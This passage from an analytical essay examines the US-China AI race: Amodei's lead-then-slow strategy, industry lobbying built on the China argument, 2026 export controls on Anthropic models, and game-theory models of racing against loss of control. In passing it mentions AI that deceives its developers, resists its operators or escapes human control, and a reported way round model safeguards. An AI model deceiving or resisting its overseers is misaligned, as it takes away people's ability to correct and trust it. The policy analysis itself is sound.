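Close competition plausibly discourages safety work, and Amodei had seen a version of this happen. Opponents of American AI legislation had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. Amodei told Schneider that this argument was "absolutely correct" as things stood, and he wanted a lead over China partly so that it would stop being correct. But politicians can call any lead fragile, and Amodei does not say how large a lead would have to be before they stopped doing so.

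A lead over China also does nothing about competition among American companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be trying to beat each other even if every Chinese laboratory closed. Amodei acknowledged the problem in a footnote to his April 2025 essay, where he doubted that companies would slow down for safety even within democracies and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He responded in the Schneider interview, and again in January 2026, that a single law can bind all the companies in a country, while nothing comparable binds the United States and China. The distinction is sound, but it means that a lead creates only an opportunity, and safety depends on a law that makes companies use it. The tests he proposed in June 2026 would be part of such a law, since they could delay the release of a dangerous model, but they would not limit how fast companies train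 the next one.

Somebody also has to be willing to give up part of the lead, and the favourable future that Anthropic describes for 2028 does not include Amodei's idea of giving up six months of it. In that future, the American lead is 12 to 24 months "and the lead is growing". Governments use the "breathing room" to set rules and norms, but no developer slows down. The advantage draws more countries and talented researchers to the leading side, which increases it further.

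The lead was also small at the time. Anthropic, which argues that China's shortage of compute will hold it back, estimated in May 2026 that American systems were "at least several months ahead". A six-month delay might have eliminated that lead. The policy is therefore to widen the gap first and only then slow down, and the widening has to succeed before the most dangerous systems arrive. In January 2026 Amodei called "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking for slower progress.

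The claim about talks with China is weaker than the claim about pressure. Anthropic argues that a country far ahead has more leverage because it has more to offer and more to withhold. Amodei told Schneider that, as he understood it, the Chinese side had shown little interest when the US government sent a delegation to discuss AI safety. He thought treaties might make AI perhaps 10% safer, and that only strong evidence that AI threatened every country could achieve much more. Such evidence would matter to Beijing whether it was ahead or behind. A government that is behind also has a reason to refuse safety rules, because rules agreed at that point could lock in its inferior position. Anthropic gives no example of a rival that became more cooperative as it fell further behind.

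### Repression by democracies

Amodei's plan would give democratic governments very powerful tools for surveillance and war, which those governments could use against their own citizens. Responding to his January 2026 essay, the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs objected that he was working to hand this power to "the world's most lethal military machine", whose commander had just invaded a country. It also said he took a simplistic view of international relations, as good democracies against bad autocracies. The Decoder reported that other critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

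The charge of simplicity is only partly fair, because Amodei also sees a risk from democracies. On his list of actors who might use AI to seize power, democracies that are competitive in AI come directly after the CCP, and AI companies come further down. He argues that the usual safeguards may fail because AI needs very few operators. Repressive governments have always needed many soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse. With AI, a small group could act without everyone else's consent. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body.

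Amodei responds to the objection by arguing that democracies should limit their own use of AI. He says they should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home altogether. He finds fully autonomous weapons a harder case because he thinks democracies such as Ukraine and Taiwan may need them. For these weapons, he asks for great caution and more than a handful of "fingers on the button".

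In June 2026 he turned some of this into legislative proposals. They would ban governments from using fully autonomous weapons at home. Such weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch controlled by a legal panel or the judiciary. Agencies could no longer buy data about Americans from private companies and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's.

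These limits are specific, and they show that Amodei does not simply trust democracies. But most of them would need new laws, while the United States already restricts chip sales and its military already buys AI. Amodei complains in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in that time. So the governments he wants to strengthen could have the tools well before the limits are in place. He asks for both, but he does not make the tools conditional on the limits.

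He also wants every member of the coalition to reject AI-powered repression and to have safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. These conditions could restrain a small country that wants access to chips, but they would do little to restrain the United States, which sets the rules on chip exports and which no ally could easily expel. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a member still qualifies.

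Amodei's approach may be better than the alternative. If democracies wait until their laws are ready, they may face a government that has better AI and accepts no such limits. Voters can also remove a democratic government that abuses its power, but only if elections keep working, and Amodei fears that AI could let a few people hold on to power without needing anyone else's cooperation.

### What the coalition offers to its adversaries

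The strategy is supposed to end with autocracies accepting the coalition's terms, yet much of it threatens their governments. The coalition would seek military superiority over them, cut them off from chips and isolate them. A government that accepted the benefits on offer would also be helping to end its own rule. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a favourable commentary on the 2024 essay, describes the plan as offering autocracies the benefits of AI so that they stop competing, and then using the same technology to defeat their censorship. Amodei had written about giving everyone in a dictatorship an unblockable AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

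In January 2026 he went further, suggesting that democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also described a stronger position, that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. He worried that such AI might endanger democracies by finding and striking their nuclear submarines, which would leave them unable to deter an attack. Officials in Beijing could apply the same reasoning to a coalition that openly seeks an overwhelming lead, and they would have to do so while they could still prevent that lead.

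Amodei's reply has become more generous over time. He told Schneider that the plan was not to "crush our adversaries", which he did not think would work anyway. The United States could let people in China use its models over the internet to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs. In the long run, he said, AI would need some kind of international governance, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. By June 2026, the coalition he described was open to any country that met its standards, each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and ideally the whole world would join.

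This is a real offer for many countries. A government that has no frontier AI and no great fear of its citizens could gain medicines, chips and protection by joining, and would give up little. The reply is much less convincing for China. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Amodei describes the CCP as already running a high-tech surveillance state. To join, the party would have to dismantle part of the system that keeps it in power, which is hard to reconcile with China having full authority over its own affairs. The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the plan as like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

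Amodei seems to expect a refusal. He writes that if the whole world will not join, the coalition still puts democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain committed to repression. This is a coherent plan for living with a hostile China, but it gives up the 2024 hope that the worst adversaries would eventually take the deal, and it leaves the Chinese government with strong reason to keep building AI as fast as its chips allow.

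## What the China argument is used to ask for in Washington

Anthropic wants the United States to keep its best chips out of China. Nvidia calls the restrictions "misguided" and argues that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world", as Transformer reported. Each company can tell officials that its policy would help America beat China because people in Washington use "winning" in two senses.

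### Two meanings of winning

For Anthropic, winning means the United States and its allies getting AGI, or something close to it, before China does. Many of Joe Biden's officials came to agree. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, policymakers began to expect AGI to arrive soon and suddenly. Anyone who expects this, and fears that the first country with AGI will dominate the rest, will see each advanced chip that reaches China as a loss. The Biden administration had begun restricting chip sales in October 2022 and was still adding rules in its last month in office.

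David Sacks, an investor who became Donald Trump's "AI czar", said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything an AI product needs, from chips to software. On this view, America wins by market share, so it should export its chips and models as widely as it can. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is far off, there is little reason to give up sales now to delay China from reaching it.

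Huang's July 2026 open letter against restricting downloadable AI models fits the same view, since every American model that foreign developers adopt adds to the American share. The letter also fits Nvidia's interests, because anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it.

People who expect AGI soon can fear both China and losing control of AI, because they expect the technology to be extremely powerful. Amodei fears both. In the market-share view, AI is a product like an operating system, which may be faulty or unpopular but won't escape human control. Precautions then look like lost sales, because a developer that delays a model for safety tests, or keeps its weights private so that it can still switch the model off, gives a Chinese competitor time to win customers. Amodei's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety makes no sense in this view, because the leader has to defend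 its market share every year and can never slow down.

Worry about AI can itself be treated as a danger. In January 2026 Sacks warned that too much "pessimism" could make the country lose the race, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Bessent's remark leaves some room for safety, since a country whose technology everyone uses could insist on safe design everywhere. But somebody in Washington would have to want that, and competing for customers gives nobody a reason to.

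### Military contracts and Wang's advertisement

An early use of the China argument was to seek more military spending on AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that unless the United States acted, it would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, Responsible Statecraft's critical account of the industry's lobbying, quotes the warning. The commission, many of whose members came from industry, asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

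Some of those suppliers made the same case. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, argued that either "we" would own AI or China and Russia would. His company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

Wang's most public appeal was his full-page advertisement in the Washington Post on 21 January 2025. He told Albergotti (2025), who first reported the ad in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that he was responding to a new White House that planned to support technology aggressively and wanted the industry's advice. A code in the ad linked to Scale AI's letter *Win the AI War*, in which Wang wrote that China's government outspends America's about ten to one on putting AI to use. He cites no source for this ratio, which may measure something different from the figure he gave Congress.

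Despite the letter's title, none of its five steps is specifically military. Wang asks for cheap energy, a task force on the AI workforce, and federal agencies that are "AI-ready" by 2027. His most specific complaint is about how the government divides its AI spending. He says it puts about 90% into algorithms, while leading companies spend 60% on compute, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms. Wang, whose company Scale AI sells data, wants the government to copy the companies' split.

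His last step is "Ensure safety without stifling innovation". He wants the government to test frontier models for unforeseen risks and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write the standards. The tests could in principle cover a model that resists its operators, but he does not mention that possibility.

By then several companies had dropped their objections to military work. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses of its tools in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security that November, and Google ended its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, connects these changes with a shift under Biden towards treating AI as a security matter. The timing fits, though the prospect of a large new customer could also explain the changes.

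### SB 1047 and the campaign against state laws

Technology companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation well before the debate over frontier AI. Zuckerberg gave his 2018 warning to the Senate at a hearing about a scandal over Facebook users' data. According to the AI Now Institute, the industry later used the idea of an arms race with China to oppose a federal privacy law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. None of these proposals had much to do with whether America could build the most capable AI.

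California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It is hard to tell how much the China argument contributed to the veto, because opponents also made economic arguments about innovation and because, according to Responsible Statecraft, the security argument has more force in Washington than in the states.

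Meta paid for a longer campaign, giving more than $85 million to the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group's chief executive has said a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead.

By 2025 companies were asking Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and supporters of the moratorium warned that America would lose the race to China without it, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The moratorium did not become law. In December Trump pursued the same goal by executive order, according to *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM.

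In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future raised over $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Two years earlier, Brockman had signed OpenAI's proposal for inspections and compulsory audits of the most powerful systems. Meta also launched two super PACs, one for California and one for candidates in state elections.

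Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that dropping safety rules to win a race fails even as national security policy. He says it makes sense only if leads last, rules slow developers down, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are wrong, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That makes a durable lead harder to promise, but a politician who already fears China could see it as a reason to hurry.

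How much a safety test affects the race depends on how long it takes. If the US leads by several months, a few weeks of testing would use up little of that lead, but a year would use up all of it. The slogan "letting China take the lead" doesn't account for this difference, so people can use it equally well against a light rule or a heavy one.

### What three companies told the White House in March 2025

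In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google on 13 March. Because all three answered the same request within about a week, their filings are a good way to compare what each company used China to argue for. The newsletter Platformer reported in *America crafts an AI action plan* that companies were using DeepSeek's recent success to push for controversial policies.

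OpenAI (2025) made five proposals and gave a reason connected with China for each:

- **State laws.** Companies would share information with the federal government voluntarily and in return get relief from state laws, including any like SB 1047. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.
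- **Chips.** China would stay cut off from advanced chips and from "democratic AI". Most other countries would find it easier to buy American technology, because OpenAI wanted America to be "winning diffusion" as well.
- **Copyright.** Developers would keep the right to train on copyrighted material without permission, under the American doctrine of fair use. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers have unlimited data and Americans do not have fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".
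- **Data centres.** The government would offer tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees, and could exempt new power plants from environmental review on national security grounds. Otherwise, OpenAI warned, investors' money would go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs.
- **Government use.** Agencies would buy AI faster, because China has ambitious targets for using it in administration and the military.

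The copyright argument is the weakest of these. American developers could pay for licences, so they would not necessarily lose without an exemption, even though Chinese developers may well ignore American copyright. The same reasoning would also excuse American companies from any law that Chinese companies break. The argument about data centres is stronger, because compute limits what a developer can build, and power lines in the United States can take ten years or more to complete.

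Transformer reported that OpenAI's filing mentions China more than 30 times, which is right if abbreviations count, as they should. The filing uses "China" three times, "Chinese" twice, "PRC" (People's Republic of China) 19 times and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) 12 times, for a total of 36. OpenAI's use of "CCP" also keeps readers thinking of a hostile party rather than a country.

Anthropic (2025) refers to China six times, three of them in its recommendations on chips. The company wanted the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China, and to lower the number of chips some countries could order without review. It also wanted more money for the bureau that enforces export controls. Axios (2025) reported that Amodei and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, planned to make the case in person to the House committee on China that month.

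Google hardly used the argument. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) refers to a "global AI competition" without naming the competitor, and both of its references to China concern patents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to China | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Main use of China | A reason for every proposal | Tighter chip controls, more testing | Easier challenges to weak patents |
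| Export controls | Strict for China, looser for most others | Stricter | Fewer burdens on American cloud companies |
| Override of state AI laws | Yes | Not requested | Yes, for frontier models |
| Training on copyrighted material | Yes | Not requested | Yes |
| Closest approach to loss of control | Unspecified "AI risks" | A study of "sufficient control over" highly agentic models | "Major AI risks", unspecified |

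Google asked for the same copyright rule as OpenAI and much the same override of state laws, but barely mentioned China. Both requests evidently reflect what AI developers want in general. OpenAI tied them to competition with China, presumably because it expected that argument to sway the White House.

The dangers the three companies mention are misuse and theft, and none of them discusses misalignment or loss of control. Anthropic went furthest in discussing danger. It reported that its newest model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and said that developers should have to test for such risks if evidence showed them to be critical. Its only phrase about "control" appears in a list of measures against theft. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks".

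The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disliked how aggressively Anthropic had sidelined existential risk, though in *OpenAI #11* he called OpenAI's filing jingoistic and far worse. The audience explains much of the silence about this risk, since the administration had just revoked Biden's order on AI safety and wanted advice on keeping America dominant. Amodei discussed deceptive, power-seeking AI at length on his own website a month later, but the filings did not warn the officials who could have acted.

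Trump signed an order on AI at a summit called "Winning the AI Race" on 23 July 2025, the day his administration released its AI Action Plan. Officials promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state regulation and buy more AI, especially for the military. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that safety was among the losers. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* was more positive. It welcomed the plan's measures on safety testing and said that many of the recommendations matched Anthropic's own, but still called for strict export controls and transparency rules. The plan thus gave OpenAI and Google more of what they had asked for than it gave Anthropic.

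### How the security argument came back on AI companies in June 2026

If AI is a strategic asset that a hostile army could use against the United States, the government has a reason to control the companies that make it, and in June 2026 it began to do so.

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. He pulled back at the last moment because it might "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly telephoned him, Mitchell wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying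 firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump settled on 30 days and signed the order on 2 June.

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that deceives its developers would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Developers may let the government examine covered models before release but do not have to, and one clause rules out using the order to create compulsory licences. Trump refers to "adversaries" in the order but never to China.

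Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

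The China argument supplied part of the legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick relied on the department's power to place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on its power to demand a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Press reports traced the letter to an American company's warning that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, which could give anyone access to the models' full hacking abilities.

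Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, since the models' offensive abilities were public knowledge. But it knew of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software over the internet is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued.

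On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, linked the government's closer oversight to fears that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would misuse advanced models. Officials again feared misuse by a rival state rather than AI that its makers could not control.

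Anthropic had asked in March 2025 for export restrictions on "certain model weights" and for a better-funded enforcement bureau. The same bureau later imposed a much broader control on Anthropic's own products. The episode shows that a company making the security argument cannot decide how officials will apply it, but not that Anthropic was wrong to ask. A rule against shipping weights to China would not affect a customer in Canada, and Amodei's June 2026 proposal for a power to block dangerous models relied on independent tests, not a letter from a minister.

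The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, saw the controls as part of a campaign of retaliation against Anthropic, which had publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The government had already imposed sanctions on the company. If EFF is right, China was a pretext. According to the German broadcaster DW, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests a concern that went beyond one company. But this was a request, and Anthropic had received an order, so retaliation and the wider concern may both have played a part.

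### Commercial benefit and sincere belief

The companies that warn about China have profited from the warning, or hoped to, by using it to ask for contracts, cheap power and relief from state laws. They knew that it persuaded people. Marc Andreessen, whose firm fought SB 1047, has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds once he brings up China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2017, Altman reportedly failed to produce any evidence for the Chinese project he was warning intelligence officials about.

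A company's position on China also tends to match what it sells. Nvidia sells chips and wants to export them. Scale AI sells data and thinks the government spends too little on it. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, wants to keep chips from them. The match is closer than it would be if executives were simply weighing the evidence.

But people may choose their business because of what they already believe. Someone convinced that very powerful AI is a few years away is more likely to end up running Anthropic than Nvidia. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 arguing that the free world's survival depended on building AI before China, and soon afterwards started an investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion. Critics see a conflict of interest, but someone who believed the forecast would also invest in it.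 The fund is weaker evidence of what he believes about China, because it mostly buys shares in energy, chips and data centres, which can rise whether or not China is racing.

The argument also came from people who did not stand to profit from it. Jason Matheny and other officials behind the 2022 export controls came from research institutes and government, where limiting Nvidia's chip sales would not raise anyone's pay. Their fear of China may still have been mistaken.

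People who only pretend to believe something will usually stop when it harms their interests, so what they lose by a belief is better evidence of sincerity than what they gain. By this test Anthropic does fairly well. It turned down military uses that its own argument about beating autocracies might have justified, and EFF estimates that the resulting sanctions would have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars if the courts had not intervened. This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says about limits on democratic governments, but weaker evidence that he means what he says about China, since chip controls cost his company little. Zuckerberg does worse. In 2016, when Facebook wanted access to the Chinese market, he jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the government, and two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors.

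Even a speaker whose motives are entirely commercial can be right. Huang's argument for exports is the easiest to predict from his company's finances. Its soundness depends on whether American sales would discourage China from building its own chips or mainly help it train better models, and Nvidia's profits are no evidence either way.

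## Whether one can consistently race China and fear losing control of AI

Several people who want America to beat China also say that American AI might escape human control. The Internet Governance Project calls this combination incoherent. It argues that fear of losing control is a reason to slow down and work with other countries, while a race is a reason to speed up alone.

The charge of inconsistency conflates the truth of two beliefs, the choice of a policy and a person's conduct. Both beliefs can easily be true, but whether one policy can serve both depends on quantities that nobody knows well. We can judge whether a speaker acts on both beliefs by what they ask for and what they are willing to give up.

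### Two compatible beliefs

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect from superintelligence. The "dominance doctrine" is that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The "extinction doctrine" is that humanity will lose control of it and probably die out or lose power for good. The "replacement doctrine" is that AI will take over much human work without letting one country conquer the rest or causing human extinction.

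The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its makers can control it. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between the doctrines. That is reasonable, because someone who thinks AI's makers will probably keep control, but might not, should care both about who gets superintelligence first and about how carefully they build it.

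Max Tegmark, who rejects the race altogether, sees the disagreement similarly. In *The Hopium Wars* he writes that Amodei and other supporters of an American lead accept that smarter-than-human machines could take over, and differ from him only in predicting that humans will keep control. So both positions are consistent, and the two sides disagree about how likely humans are to lose control.

### The value of rushing and the value of slowing down

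A small calculation shows why holding both beliefs doesn't settle what to do. Suppose that either a coalition of democracies or China will build superintelligence first. Count the outcome as 1 if the democracies build it and keep control, and as 0 if whoever builds it loses control. The value of a policy is then:

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − c′)v

Here w is the chance that the democracies win the race, c is the chance of catastrophe if they do, and c′ is the chance of catastrophe if China does. The value of a safe authoritarian lead is v, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

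All the numbers in this example are invented. Let v and c′ both be 0.3. Rushing gives the democracies a 90% chance of getting there first and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they get there first. Slowing down lowers those chances to 70% and 10%.

| Policy | w | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.696 |
| Slowing | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| Rushing, if it is more dangerous | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.651 |
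| Slowing, if it costs more of the lead | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.624 |

In the first row, the democratic term is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and the Chinese term is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.021. The first two policies score almost equally. If rushing carries a 30% chance of catastrophe instead of 25%, slowing down is clearly better. If slowing down cuts the chance of being first to 60% instead of 70%, rushing is clearly better. Nobody can estimate either quantity that precisely, so two people with the same two fears can recommend opposite policies without either making a logical error.

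The value of v matters as much, and it is more a political judgement than a technical one. With the original figures for w and c, rushing is the better choice only if v is below about 0.32. Someone who thinks a permanent Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction sets v at 0 and rushes. Someone who thinks life under it would be bad, but that people could eventually recover, might set v at 0.5 and slow down.

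The calculation also shows why Amodei gives chip controls so much weight. If the controls let the democracies slow down and still keep a 90% chance of being first, w is 0.9, c is 0.10 and the value rises to 0.831, well above any row in the table. So a policy could in principle address both fears. But the model leaves out war and the option that nobody builds superintelligence. It also treats the builders' carelessness and China's speed as fixed, though both can change.

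### How competition affects safety

The risk that AI developers cause a catastrophe depends partly on how much care they take, and competition affects that. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much care competing teams would take if each acted in its own interest.

In their model, each team has a random level of skill at building AI, between zero and a maximum. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

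A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 after any disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity equals 1 minus the v in the earlier calculation, so a v of 0.3 corresponds to an enmity of 0.7.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Teams might reach it gradually, as each reduces its precautions in response to the others.

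When every team knows every other team's skill, the most skilled team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead in skill over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, for a value of just under 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its safety to win.

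This is good theoretical support for Amodei's argument, because a bigger lead makes the winner safer without anybody forcing it to be. But enmity matters just as much as the lead. Reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 would give complete safety with the same lead of 0.4. Chip controls may widen the lead, while calling a rival's victory intolerable raises enmity. If the lead and enmity both double, the leader is no safer than before.

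The number of teams and what they know about each other also change the risk. If skill can reach a maximum of 2, so that it counts for up to twice as much as safety, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
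| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only unskilled teams take big risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are many teams. In the race with China, the teams include American companies competing with each other.

Knowing rivals' progress makes things worse because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. This is a problem for proposals that the US and China inspect each other's data centres, since inspectors might reveal that the race is close. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes trust harder, and that an agreement could let teams take more care than they would on their own. Inspections are therefore safest when paired with a limit that binds both sides.

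In this very simple model, each team chooses its level of safety once, there is a single finish line, and everyone knows exactly how much danger a shortcut adds. Real companies disagree about that danger, so the most optimistic one may take the biggest risks. The model is useful for showing whether a factor raises or lowers the danger, but its percentages don't predict anything about actual AI companies.

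### What changes if China reacts

The worked example assumed that China moves at the same speed whatever the democracies do. Suppose that American rushing makes China rush too. The democracies' chance of being first might fall to 80%, while the chance of catastrophe might rise to 30% if they were first and 40% if China was. The value of rushing would then drop from 0.696 to 0.596, far below that of slowing down. But if China treated an American slowdown as an opportunity, and this cut the democracies' chance of being first to 50%, slowing down would be worth only 0.555. These numbers are invented too, but they show that China's likely reaction can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

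Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept advocates' assumptions that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They then ask what China would do if these assumptions were true.

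China would regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might sabotage or bomb the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the US would have no reason to race. The US might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it could win, which would require a race so close that the US had no time to spare for safety.

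Their most original argument is about loss of control. They take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the assumptions behind the race make it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI able to defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, since other countries could keep up or intervene in time if progress were gradual. Very fast progress also leaves researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling each new system. Raising the prize for winning in the calculation therefore requires changing c as well.

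Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. That supports their claim that a treaty could work even if verification is far from perfect.

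The conclusion depends heavily on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need better than even odds that the other side was holding back before holding back itself, and if it were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. How much a lone winner gets depends on how likely it is to keep control of its AI, and governments may disagree about that. Officials in either capital who think control is easy will value winning alone far more than Katzke and Futerman do. Chinese officials' beliefs about control are therefore crucial, but Chinese plans and statements give only partial evidence of them.

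Katzke and Futerman also show that a state could sensibly race while fearing loss of control. They imagine that the US is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. The US also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the US. It considers domination by China as bad as loss of control. A government that puts its own survival first would go ahead. Katzke and Futerman propose reducing the 20% by giving each side good evidence that the other is not building superintelligence.

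They are optimistic about that evidence because satellites can detect large data centres, and whistleblowers and auditors can report on what happens inside. But they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to detect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If they are right, a country's fear of its rival and its fear of losing control of AI could both be reasons to sign the same treaty.

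### A lead as a margin for safety work

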